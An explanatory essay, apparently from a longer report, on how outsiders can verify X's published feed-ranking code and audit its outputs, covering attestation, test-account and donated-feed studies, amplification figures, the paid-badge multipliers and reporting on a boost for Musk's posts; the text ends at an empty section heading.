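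A reproducible build shows that a given file came from the published source. The main difficulty is the engineering time required, since a single stray timestamp spoils the match. A compromised compiler can also defeat the check. Ken Thompson, who helped create Unix, showed in 1984 that such a compiler can insert a back door into the programs it builds, including new copies of itself, without leaving a trace in any source code. Everyone who used that compiler would get the same compromised file and wrongly conclude that it was safe. Building with several unrelated compilers makes the back door much harder to hide.

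Users of a phone app have its file and can compare it with the published build, but a feed's program is on X's servers, so X could publish one build and run another. Hardware attestation is meant to let outsiders check which build the server has loaded. It uses a processor that contains a secret key from its manufacturer. When the server starts a protected program, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with the key. Someone elsewhere can check the signature with the manufacturer and compare the fingerprint with that of the published build. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, a genuine chip has loaded the published build.

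Apple uses this method in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the software for these servers in a log from which it cannot remove entries without detection, and the phone sends data only to servers whose software is in the log. Without this check, a company could attest a few servers running the published code and send the real traffic to others. X could build the same check into its app, but X also writes the app, so outsiders would have to examine that too.

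Attestation covers only what the fingerprint includes, so a server could load the published program and still rank by unpublished configuration values or model parameters. To prevent this, X would have to include those values in the fingerprint or have the program accept only values that appear in a public log. That would slow down the engineers' experiments.

Attestation is also less reliable when the company being checked controls the hardware. Customers mostly use it to protect their data from a cloud company or an intruder, and they trust the chip to keep its key secret even from the people who run the building. In 2018 an attack called Foreshadow extracted attestation keys from Intel processors, and in 2025 the TEE.fail attack did so on newer Intel and AMD systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000 and a connection to the server's memory. An attack like TEE.fail requires physical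 access, which an intruder would struggle to get but a platform faking its own attestations would already have. Faking them would still be a deliberate fraud involving several employees, which is much riskier than publishing an outdated file.

### Inspectors with inside access

An inspector can look at the servers directly. Depending on what the company or the law allows, the inspector can read source code, build records, live settings and logs, and talk to engineers. People outside learn only the inspector's conclusion, so how much they can trust the check depends on the inspector's competence, independence and freedom to report.

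Under TikTok's failed offer to the American government, Oracle would have reviewed the code, compiled the app itself and delivered it to the app stores. TikTok's American service would also have run in Oracle's cloud. Nobody would have needed to check that the two versions matched, because Oracle would have built the running code from the code it had reviewed. This is the most convincing way any large platform has proposed to show that reviewed code is the code in use. TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion on the wider programme, which included moving Americans' data.

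Oracle's independence has since become harder to defend. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over data protection and algorithm security for TikTok in the United States. Oracle owns 15% of the venture and is also its security partner, responsible for checking that the venture keeps to the agreed terms. As a part owner, Oracle has a reason to find problems early but also a reason not to disclose them.

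Musk has promised to let outside reviewers compare X's public code with the code on its servers, which would need much less machinery. On 25 July 2026 he said that outsiders would audit the code the following month. IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026) ("Musk pushes to open all of X's code, saying only full transparency can win trust") noted that X had not named an auditor, explained how the audit would work, or said whether the public would get a single snapshot of the code or a version that X kept up to date.

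X published the code in August, though not all of it, and no one seems to have published a verification that it is the code in use. A reviewer with access to the servers could have checked in minutes whether the rule that puzzled Mick in December was in force. On the evidence so far, X has only partly kept its promise to publish the code, which it could do alone, and has not kept the part that depended on others.

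If X did let reviewers in, they would need to do more than take a tour and compare two folders of code. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. Reviewers should therefore choose real requests at random, without notice, and have the servers save all the inputs used to answer them. They could then run the public code on those inputs and compare the resulting order of posts with the order users received. Users' data would stay inside X, and the reviewers could publish the percentage that matched, as Chuai, Zhang and colleagues did for Community Notes. They would have to repeat the check regularly, because X changes its code and settings so often that a match in August would be weak evidence of a match in December.

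### When the match is perfect

If X passed all these checks, people would know which rules decide their feeds, but they would still have to judge whether those rules are good. Kroll and colleagues point out that treating people fairly requires applying rules consistently, but a company can apply an unfair rule consistently too. Proof that Twitter's 2023 boost reached every paying subscriber would not have settled whether subscribers should get one.

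Community Notes is the best example, because its published code matches the code in use nearly completely. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analysed 1.9 million notes and compared the algorithm's viewpoint scale with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries. They found that the algorithm works as intended, identifying the main political divide in each country and selecting notes that both sides accept. As a result, it displays fewer notes on divisive subjects. Notes about recent elections in the United States, Britain, France and Germany were less likely to appear than other notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti consider this a risk to elections.

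X could reply that a correction accepted by only one side persuades few people on the other, and that the system would lose the trust it depends on if it showed such notes. Selvam and colleagues cite studies in which Community Notes reduced the spread of misleading posts and increased trust in fact-checking. Both sides of this argument can agree on every line of the code, but they disagree about whether it is worse to leave a false claim about an election uncorrected or to display a correction that half the audience rejects.

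People can also game a system that runs exactly as published. Selvam and colleagues found that a coordinated group could sometimes fake agreement across viewpoints, and X has added safeguards against this.

A match also doesn't show who supplies the material that the algorithm selects from. Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by members of X's Community Notes team, reports that one program, the Community Writer, produces 52% of the notes that reach "helpful" status through contributors' ratings and that X then shows widely. Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours and has built an AI note writer, points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. Contributors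 still decide which notes appear, and X has published the Community Writer's code. But X used to only score the proposed notes and now also writes many of them, and someone who ran the scoring program before and after that change could have got a perfect match both times.

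## What can be learned from observed outputs

Outsiders can check every line of a program like Community Notes, but they still need to look at what it shows people. Output audits do this, and they cover even the parts that X leaves out of its releases, because a feed depends on the code, the live model, the settings and the data together. Researchers use four main designs, listed here from weakest to strongest.

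| Design | What it measures | Oversight question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | What the system shows to accounts with chosen features | What does it show, at least to these kinds of account? |
| Feeds donated by real users | What it shows to people with real histories | What does it show across the population? |
| Comparison of ranked and chronological feeds | How much a user's feed differs from a stated baseline | What does it show more or less of? |
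| Randomised experiments | What happens to people when their feed changes | What does it cause? |

None of these designs can explain what happened to a particular post, because a feed doesn't show which filter removed a missing post.

### Calculating amplification

Most of these studies report amplification as a percentage:

amplification = (share of ranked feed ÷ share of baseline − 1) × 100%

Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 test accounts on X in November 2024 (*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, 2026). Right-leaning political posts made up 14.9% of the accounts' chronological "Following" feeds and about 18.4% of their "For You" feeds. The "For You" feeds therefore amplified these posts by about 23% (18.4 ÷ 14.9 ≈ 1.23).

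A large percentage increase can be a small absolute change. Toxic posts had an amplification of 39%, but they were rare to begin with, so the ranked feed contained only about 1.5 more of them in every hundred posts. Political posts had an amplification of 14%, or more than five extra posts in every hundred.

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random group of users, with nearly two million active accounts, on the chronological one. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, some of them Twitter employees, later used this group to study how much ranking amplified elected politicians' posts. In results that Twitter published in 2021, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. No outsider has been able to run an experiment of that size, and even the people who ran it could not say which part of the system produced the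 difference.

### Test accounts

Researchers who run their own accounts can control what those accounts follow and do. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) set up 120 accounts on X for the weeks around the 2024 American election. Thirty followed left-leaning news outlets and leading Democrats, thirty followed the Republican equivalents, thirty followed a balanced mixture and thirty followed nobody. A program scrolled through each account's "For You" feed four times a day and saved 9.79 million posts in total. The analysis covered posts from accounts that the test account didn't follow, which made up more than half of every group's feed.

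The accounts that followed nobody got a feed that leaned right. Among the 20 authors X recommended to them most, right-leaning ones had 30.2% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 12.9%. The balanced accounts got a roughly even selection, so the skew may mainly affect newcomers who have not yet followed anyone. Compared with the balanced accounts, partisan accounts mostly got more of their own side and less of the other.

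These accounts only scrolled, unlike real users. Ye and colleagues chose this because an account that likes posts changes its own feed and becomes harder to compare with others. They therefore measured how X treats an account when the only data it has are the account's follows, not what it does once it has learned from someone's reactions.

Morosini and colleagues tried to overcome this by using GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to simulate 14 invented people. They combined ages, places and levels of education from census data with political types from the Pew Research Center, and gave each person 80 accounts. For every post, the model predicted whether that person would like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The table shows the share of each kind of post in the "Following" feed and its amplification in "For You".

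| Kind of post | Share of "Following" | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Setting groups against each other | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

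Right-leaning posts gained about as much in the feeds of left-leaning accounts as in those of right-leaning ones, so the ranking was not simply showing people more of what they agreed with. The overall fall in left-leaning posts could be due to chance, but their fall in the feeds of right-leaning accounts probably was not.

An AI agent behaves more like a person than a script does, but it still differs from an ordinary user. The instructions encouraged it to react to at least one post in five. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the people in its experiment on X liked only about one post in twenty and saw an average of 158 posts a day. Morosini and colleagues recorded a little over 200,000 posts from 1,120 accounts, or about 180 per account in 24 days. X's algorithm therefore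 had about as many posts from which to learn each agent's preferences as it gets with an ordinary user in a day or so.

Test accounts are better than any other design for changing one detail while keeping everything else the same. For each invented person, 20 accounts gave X a different age, 20 had a name that suggested a different gender and 20 connected from a different place, while the instructions to the model stayed the same. Averaged over all 14 people, these changes had no reliable effect on the feed. For individual people, 26 of 252 comparisons passed the usual 5% test of significance, about twice as many as expected by chance. X may well respond to age, gender or location differently for different kinds of user, but 20 accounts per group are too few to tell which of the 26 differences are real.

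A platform can also spot test accounts. X temporarily locked some of Morosini and colleagues' accounts until they confirmed an email address, although the researchers had spaced out the agents' actions to imitate human browsing and given each agent an internet address in the right city. Auditors can see a lock, but they might never know if a platform that wanted to look good gave suspicious accounts a cleaner feed. Neither study found signs of this, but they weren't designed to detect it. One safeguard is to collect real users' feeds at the same time and check that they agree with the test accounts' feeds.

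### How many accounts an audit needs

The number of posts in an audit can give a false impression of how much evidence it contains. Suppose researchers want to know whether political posts make up 50% of the feed for one group of accounts and 55% for another. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power. If every post were independent, they would need:

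posts per group = 7.85 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The 7.85 follows from the two chosen risks: it is (1.96 + 0.84)².

But posts in one account's feed resemble each other. If an account's first ten posts are about football, the eleventh probably is too, so it adds little information. Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation between 0 (no resemblance) and 1 (all the same). With 50 posts per account and a correlation of 0.1, the researchers must multiply the number of posts they need by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1 = 5.9. That brings the total to about 9,200 posts from about 185 accounts in each group.

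Collecting more posts from each account helps little. With 500 posts per account instead of 50, the same calculation still requires about 159 accounts, only 26 fewer. At this correlation, even unlimited posts from 30 accounts would provide no more information than 300 independent posts. With that much information from each of two groups, a study could detect a difference of about 11 percentage points, but not one of 5. Ye and colleagues had 30 accounts in each group, so their nearly ten million posts are weaker evidence than that many independent posts would be, although the largest differences they found are big enough to take seriously.

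Researchers need fewer accounts if they compare two feeds of the same account, because whatever is peculiar to that account affects both. Morosini and colleagues did this. They also treated the 14 people being played, not the 1,120 accounts, as the units when calculating the margins of error, because accounts that play the same person resemble each other. The resulting margin for toxic posts is wide, from +14% to +70%.

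### Feeds from real users

No test account can imitate a real user's years of likes, follows and arguments, so researchers ask volunteers to install a browser extension that copies their feeds. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; final version in *PNAS Nexus*, 2025). The extension copied the first ten posts from each person's ranked feed, and the researchers fetched the ten latest posts from the accounts that person followed. The participants then rated all the posts in random order.

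The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary from post to post. Differences of 0.2 usually count as small and 0.5 as medium.

| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the post | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards the other side after reading | −0.17 |
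| Reader wants to see such posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed. Researchers could not have learned this from a test account, because only real users can report what they prefer. This difference also bears on what the system rewards, since Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the ranked feed.

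*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger collection. In the summer of 2023, hundreds of American X users provided the first 100 posts from both their ranked and chronological feeds, and some did so twice. Conservative posts were 20% more frequent in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3% more frequent. Posts from news organisations were 58% less frequent, and those from political activists were 27% more frequent.

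Morosini and colleagues' test accounts received 23% more right-leaning posts, about 15 months later and using a different method. Volunteers' choices distort donated feeds, while test accounts behave artificially and may be detected. These different faults are unlikely to have produced nearly the same number by coincidence. The skew towards right-leaning posts is therefore one of the better-established facts about X's feed in those years, though the studies end in 2024 and X has since replaced its ranking model.

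Volunteers are not representative of all users. In Milli and colleagues' study, 53% of participants were under 35 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Only about one in eight people who completed Gauthier and colleagues' first survey ran the extension. Epstein and colleagues recruited their 715 X users to match national proportions of ethnicity, gender and party, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Matching helps, but people who agree to install tracking software may still be unusual in other ways. The extensions also work only in desktop browsers, so they miss what people see on their phones.

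Researchers must also decide how far down the feed to look. Milli and colleagues stopped at ten posts and cite an earlier finding that people see about 30 in a session. Ye and colleagues' accounts scrolled through 500 or more. They gave later posts less weight, using a curve in which the top fifth of the feed gets 70% of a reader's attention. Posts after the thirtieth still make up about 70% of the total weight, though few people scroll that far. Ye and colleagues based the curve on how views are distributed among an account's videos on TikTok and YouTube, which may have little to do with how attention varies by position in a feed on X.

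### How platforms can obstruct the work

Milli and colleagues got the chronological posts through Twitter's API, a service that lets outside programs request data. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of which accounts Twitter's algorithm made visible before the company became X, the API no longer offers the functions such work needs. Researchers now have to copy what appears on the screen, which is slower and violates X's terms of service if done without permission.

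Researchers who copy what appears on screen also risk losing their accounts or being sued. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected political advertisements from volunteers, saying they were endangering users' privacy. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate after the group used automated collection in its research on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case the following year, but a small research team might well abandon a project to avoid a similar lawsuit.

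Extensions are harder to manipulate than test accounts, because their users are ordinary customers behaving normally. A platform would have to identify each volunteer before it could show them anything different from what other customers see.

### The choice of baseline

In studies of X covering the same month, Ye and colleagues found that left-leaning accounts saw less content from the right, while Morosini and colleagues found that they saw more. Both findings can be correct because the studies used different baselines.

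In this invented example, right-leaning posts make up 4% of a left-leaning account's "Following" feed and 5% of its "For You" feed. They make up 15% of the "For You" feed of an account with balanced follows. The amplification of right-leaning posts is +25% when measured against the account's own "Following" feed, as Morosini and colleagues did, and −67% when measured against the balanced account, as Ye and colleagues did. The first figure measures what changes when one person switches feeds, while the second measures how differently X treats people with different follows, and much of that difference comes from the follows themselves.

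The chronological feed is the usual baseline because X offers it and it seems neutral, but it gives the most space to the accounts that post most often. News organisations post all day, which may be why they filled 27% of the chronological feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected, compared with 11% of the ranked ones. These figures are consistent both with the ranking demoting news and with the chronological feed favouring accounts that post often.

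Ranking also affects the chronological feed indirectly. Milli and colleagues point out that people follow accounts they discovered in the ranked feed, and that authors learn to write what the ranking favours. Gauthier and colleagues measured the first effect by randomly moving some users of the chronological feed to the ranked one. After about seven weeks, the chronological feeds of the people who were moved would have shown them 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of those who were not. An audit that used these people's chronological feeds as a baseline would attribute the extra posts to the users' own choices and so underestimate the influence of the ranking.

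Milli and colleagues tried a different baseline: the ten posts, out of about twenty, that each person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the ranked one, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. People who worry about anger and people who worry about echo chambers would disagree about whether such a feed is an improvement, so it is no more neutral a baseline than the others.

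### Assigning people to a feed

Comparing feeds can show what people see, but not how it affects them. To measure the effects, researchers need to change the feeds of a randomly chosen group and leave the other people's feeds alone. With enough people, the two groups will be alike in everything else, so any later difference between them is probably due to the change.

X let users choose between the two feeds, so Gauthier and colleagues could do this without the company's help. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before. Among these, the ones who switched to the ranked feed ended up more conservative on several questions:

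- 25.2% found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.
- They were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.
- An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.

The ranked feed did not change which party people supported or how they felt about the other party. Among people who had started on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological feed had no detectable effect on their answers to any political question.

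Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. People who tried the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, and people who left it kept following the accounts they had found there. This explanation fits the data, but people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been different from the start. They were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these traits did not change the result, though the researchers acknowledge that they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a wish for control. There is good evidence that switching the ranking on has an effect, but the evidence that the effect persists after people switch it off again is more indirect, because nobody in the study switched it on and then off.

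### When the ranking changes during the study

In a well-known experiment around the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. The switch substantially changed what users saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but it had no measurable effect on their political attitudes or their feelings about the other party.

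In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in a letter to *Science*, which had published the experiment, that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the people who kept the ranked feed saw less misinformation than usual. Suppose untrustworthy news normally makes up 8% of the ranked feed and 5% of the chronological one, and the emergency measures cut the first figure to 5%. An experiment that winter would find no difference between the feeds, and readers would wrongly conclude that the normal ranking is harmless.

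The comparison is still valid despite the objection, because both groups lived through the same weeks, and the result stands for the ranking Facebook was using then. But the objection does limit what anyone can conclude about Facebook's ranking in an ordinary month. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the experiment may instead have found nothing because most people had already spent years on the ranked feed and kept following the accounts it had led them to. Both explanations could be true.

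Gauthier and colleagues note that a platform can change its algorithm during any study, including one run independently of the platform, without telling the researchers. Published code can help researchers detect such changes, even if they never use it to predict a feed. A seven-week experiment on X that began in mid-September 2026 would have run through at least two changes to the ranking weight for "not interested". Because X now publishes these values, the researchers would know about the changes and could compare the weeks before and after each one.

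### Re-ranking the feed from outside

Researchers can also test rankings that no platform offers. A browser extension intercepts the feed before it reaches the screen, sends it to the researchers' server and displays the posts in a new order. Piccardi and colleagues used this method on X for ten days in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 participants, and published the final version of their paper in *Science* in 2025.

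A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to any cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes made up about a tenth of the average feed. In one experiment, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed for half of the participants. In a second experiment with different participants, it added more such posts. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party before and after the experiment, on a scale from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm).

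| Experiment | Change in exposure to such posts | Change in warmth towards the other party | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | −91% | +2.1 degrees | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| More hostile posts | +23% | −2.5 degrees | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Both ranges come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that Americans' feelings towards the other party took about three years to cool by a similar amount. Three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The experiments found no significant change in how much people used X or how often they liked posts, though a larger study might find one.

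This result is compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' finding that the ranked feed had no effect on feelings towards the other party, because the two studies compared X's ranking with different alternatives. Gauthier and colleagues used a chronological feed, which also contains hostile posts, while Piccardi and colleagues used a version of the ranked feed with almost none. A ranking can therefore affect how people feel about their opponents even if X's own ranking is no worse in this respect than a chronological feed.

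Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether such effects last. They used a browser extension to change Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months around the 2024 election, in a study with 9,386 participants. The study included five rankings, three of which they had selected in a competition among researchers. One ranking moved up posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and a second did the same but also moved down insults and outrage. A third added news from reliable sources. The other two replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties and the other with posts that a language model predicted both sides would value.

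On average, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees, a small change that offsets about two and a half years of the long-term widening. Participants spent 0.32 minutes a day longer on X, but less time on Facebook and Reddit. They also reported slightly worse experiences, and the rankings had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. Only the ranking that moved insults down and the one that added news reduced polarisation significantly on their own.

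More than 17,000 people had installed the extension, but the last survey received only 3,739 responses. Stray and colleagues found no sign of the most damaging kind of loss, in which more people leave one group than another. The participants who stayed may still have been unusually patient, and the extension did not work on phones. If everyone had the new ranking, its effect might be larger, since authors would start writing for it, or smaller, if they found ways to exploit it. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people among hundreds of millions cannot measure either possibility.

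### From a skew to its cause

None of these studies shows which part of the system makes conservative posts more frequent in the ranked feed. Epstein and colleagues found that X tends to amplify posts that clash with a user's values, and they went further than most in trying to find which part of the system was responsible. Three of them explain how they narrowed down the reason in an article republished by Stuff.

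The researchers found that people mostly don't follow accounts that clash with their values, and that they react to plenty of posts that reflect their values. But replies, which made up just 6.8% of the interactions, often went to posts that clashed with the user's values. The researchers concluded that X's system gives these rare replies much more weight than the common likes. The effect was more than four times as strong for Democrats as for Republicans, apparently because Democrats replied more often to posts they objected to.

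Feeds alone could not have justified this conclusion, since they don't show how much a reply counts. The ranking weights that Twitter published in 2023 make the conclusion far more plausible, because a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a like. In August 2026, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed part of it, writing that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" (posts designed to make people angry) and that X had known about it. Bier added that July's boost for replies to friends' posts had reduced ragebait about tenfold.

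Replies may still not fully explain why X's ranked feed contained more toxic posts. Morosini and colleagues' agents could like, follow and read but not reply, yet X showed the left-leaning agents 80% more toxic posts in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The model may have learned from real people who follow similar accounts that such users reply to toxic posts, or another part of the system may have been responsible.

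X could measure how the reply weight affects ragebait by changing the weight for a random group of users and leaving everything else alone. It probably already has figures from before and after the July change, because Bier's claim of a tenfold reduction implies that someone measured ragebait both times, but it has not published them. Outsiders could test the claim only if someone had collected feeds before and after the change, and they would have to separate its effect from that of everything else X changed that summer.

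## Two questions examined through both code and outputs

People have argued for years about whether a paid badge on X increases a user's reach, and whether the system favours Elon Musk's posts. Both questions have been studied through the code and through what users saw, so the two methods can be compared.

### The paid badge in the code

Twitter's blue checkmark used to mark accounts that the company had verified as authentic and notable. In November 2022 Twitter began to sell it with a subscription, then called Twitter Blue and now Premium. (The European Commission later fined X partly over the badge's design, but that decision did not concern ranking.)

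By default, the March 2023 code multiplied a subscriber's score by 4 for viewers who followed the subscriber and by 2 for everyone else. In a follower's feed, a subscriber's post that scored 0.11 would rise to 0.44 and outrank a post that scored 0.40 from an account without the badge. Messing quoted a reader who noticed that the first change anyone proposed to the public code was to lower these multipliers. In July 2023 Twitter added smaller multipliers for creators eligible to sell subscriptions, 1.1 for followers and 1.3 for others.

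Bekavac and Mayer traced the badge through the 2025 code and found that all these multipliers were gone, but the badge could still affect reach less directly. The ranking model received the badge as an input. An older recommendation service, which the push notification code still called, put subscribers' posts first by default. The system also passed the viewer's subscription status to the service that sets ranking values, so X could rank posts differently for paying viewers.

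The 2026 repository seems to contain no explicit boost for subscribers. Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists the August weights and multipliers, including discounts for strangers' posts and for repeated posts by one author, but lists nothing for subscribers. This fits the statement in *x algorithm*, the documentation from Musk's AI company xAI, that the new system has no hand-engineered features. But the system still looks up each author's verification status, and a trained model could learn to favour subscribers without an explicit rule. If people react more to subscribers' posts, perhaps because active and popular authors are more likely to subscribe, the model may predict more reactions to those posts.

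Press reports have been less careful. VentureBeat wrote that the January 2026 code gives paying accounts a higher base score before it evaluates their posts. This may be a confused description of the old reputation score, which gave verified accounts the largest starting value. Glitchwire's *X Open-Sources Its Algorithm Again* (May 2026) presented the multipliers of 4 and 2 as current, although they had disappeared from the public code by September 2025.

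### Why a doubled score is not a doubled audience

Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, warned against reading the multipliers as gains in reach, and an invented example shows why. Suppose that 1,000 people who don't follow an author open the app, and each sees the author's post only if its final score is at least 0.40. The badge doubles the score, so the post also reaches the people for whom it would otherwise have scored between 0.20 and 0.40.

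| Invented post | People for whom it scores at least 0.40 | People for whom it scores 0.20 to 0.40 | Audience with the badge | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke most people enjoy | 800 | 100 | 900 | 1.1 times |
| A recipe | 100 | 100 | 200 | 2 times |
| A dull announcement | 10 | 290 | 300 | 30 times |

The same multiplier barely helps the joke, which most people would have seen anyway, but makes the announcement's audience 30 times as large. It does nothing for a post the system never retrieved. The gain also shrinks as more authors subscribe. If every competing post came from a subscriber, all the scores would double and the order would stay the same.

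### Measurements of subscribers' reach

The best independent measurement comes from *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, which reanalysed the feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected from volunteers between 11 and 27 February 2023. The researchers matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones. They took 2,667 accounts that at least three participants followed, including 691 subscribers, and counted how many participants had each account in their ranked feeds and in their chronological feeds.

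Subscribers gained no more visibility from the ranked feed than accounts without a badge, after adjusting for followers, political leaning, kinds of post and whether Musk had interacted with the account. The small difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.39). Businesses and government bodies, which had their own badges, lost visibility.

This is hard to reconcile with a large boost for established accounts. The same analysis detected an average gain of 1.5 participants among the 217 accounts that Musk had replied to or retweeted. There were three times as many subscribers, so it would probably have detected a gain of that size from the badge.

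This has several possible explanations. The public repository begins on 31 March, so it cannot show whether the multipliers had the same values in February, though the researchers think the algorithm was very similar. Journalists and celebrities kept the old free checkmark until April, and the study has no separate category for them, so some may be in the comparison group. The study also excluded little-known accounts, which might gain more from a boost.

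In *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?*, Barrie (2022) compared accounts with themselves over time, which removes lasting differences between people who buy a badge and people who don't. The study included 961 accounts that were central to far-right networks and bought the badge when it first went on sale, from 9 to 11 November 2022. Retweets of their posts rose by 70% and likes by 14% after Musk took over the company on 27 October, with no obvious further rise after they bought the badge. Among 933 other buyers, retweets rose by 28% and likes by 4% after the takeover.

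Someone who simply compared the months before and after the purchase would have attributed to the badge an increase that began two weeks earlier. But Barrie's data end in November 2022, less than three weeks after the sale and four months before anyone outside Twitter saw the multipliers. The data also record reactions, not views, so the study provides little evidence about the boost in the 2023 code.

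Glitchwire reports a much larger figure from Buffer, a company that sells social media tools. Buffer analysed 18.8 million posts and found that Premium accounts had about ten times the reach of others. That figure is not adjusted for differences between the two groups. Someone who posts for a living is more likely to pay for Premium and probably had a larger audience to begin with. *Account Verification on Social Media* (2023), which compared 157 early subscribers with 173 holders of the old badge and 149 randomly chosen accounts, also found that subscribers were mostly personal accounts, promoted cryptocurrency more and were warmer towards Musk.

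Researchers could test, without X's help, whether subscribing itself increases views or whether the people who subscribe would get more views anyway. They could recruit people who want a subscription, buy one for a randomly chosen half of them, and compare the views on the two groups' posts. Views vary so much from post to post that the study would need many participants, but a subscription costs only a few dollars a month. Until someone does this, there is good evidence that Twitter built a boost for subscribers, but not that subscribing today increases anyone's reach.

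### The "author_is_elon" label

The 2023 code labeled Musk's posts "author_is_elon" and also had labels for Republicans, Democrats and "power users". According to comments in the code, which Fortune quoted, the labels were "used purely for metrics collection" and helped the company avoid changes that harmed one group more than others. Musk said he had not known about the labels and that the system should not divide people into Republicans and Democrats.

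That explanation is plausible for the two parties, since a company may want to know whether a new feature hurts one of them. It is less plausible for Musk, who owned the company and was the only member of his group. Messing pointed out that engineers would want this kind of measurement if they had boosted Musk's posts and needed to see how the boost worked.

But the label is not itself a boost, and the boosts that Bekavac and Mayer list from the 2023 releases are for subscribers and eligible creators, not for Musk. Twitter could have removed a boost for Musk before it published the code, kept it in an unpublished setting, or never had one.

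### What employees told Platformer

Six weeks before the code came out, the technology newsletter Platformer described such a boost in detail in *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, drawing on documents and people familiar with the events. On Sunday 12 February 2023, a post by Musk about the Super Bowl received about 9.1 million impressions, while a similar one by President Biden received nearly 29 million. Musk flew back to California that night to demand an explanation, and about 80 people worked on the problem.

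Platformer reported that by Monday afternoon, engineers had multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000 and exempted them from the filters and from the rules that stop one account from flooding a feed. Staff called this a "power user multiplier", although it applied only to Musk. By one internal estimate, over 90% of Musk's followers now saw his posts. The company had lowered the factor but not removed it by the time the story appeared on Tuesday.

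Engineers had considered other reasons for Musk's low numbers. Many people had blocked or muted the account, and one engineer, whom Musk then fired, had said that public interest was declining. But some staff believed that, because of a fault, Musk's posts appeared only about half as often as they should have. If they were right, part of the work was an ordinary repair, though the thousandfold multiplier for one person was not.

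Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a "disgruntled employee" (Fortune, 2023). In a post quoted in Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy* (2023), he said that six months of likes and views relative to follower numbers disproved the claim, and mentioned a brief bug. Six months of figures are a poor test of a change that was then four days old, because a few unusual days would hardly affect them. A bug might explain a sudden flood of posts, but not the detailed account of a deliberate change. On the day of the flood, Musk had asked users to wait "while we make adjustments" to the algorithm, which is consistent with either a bug or a deliberate change.

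### Musk's posts in real feeds

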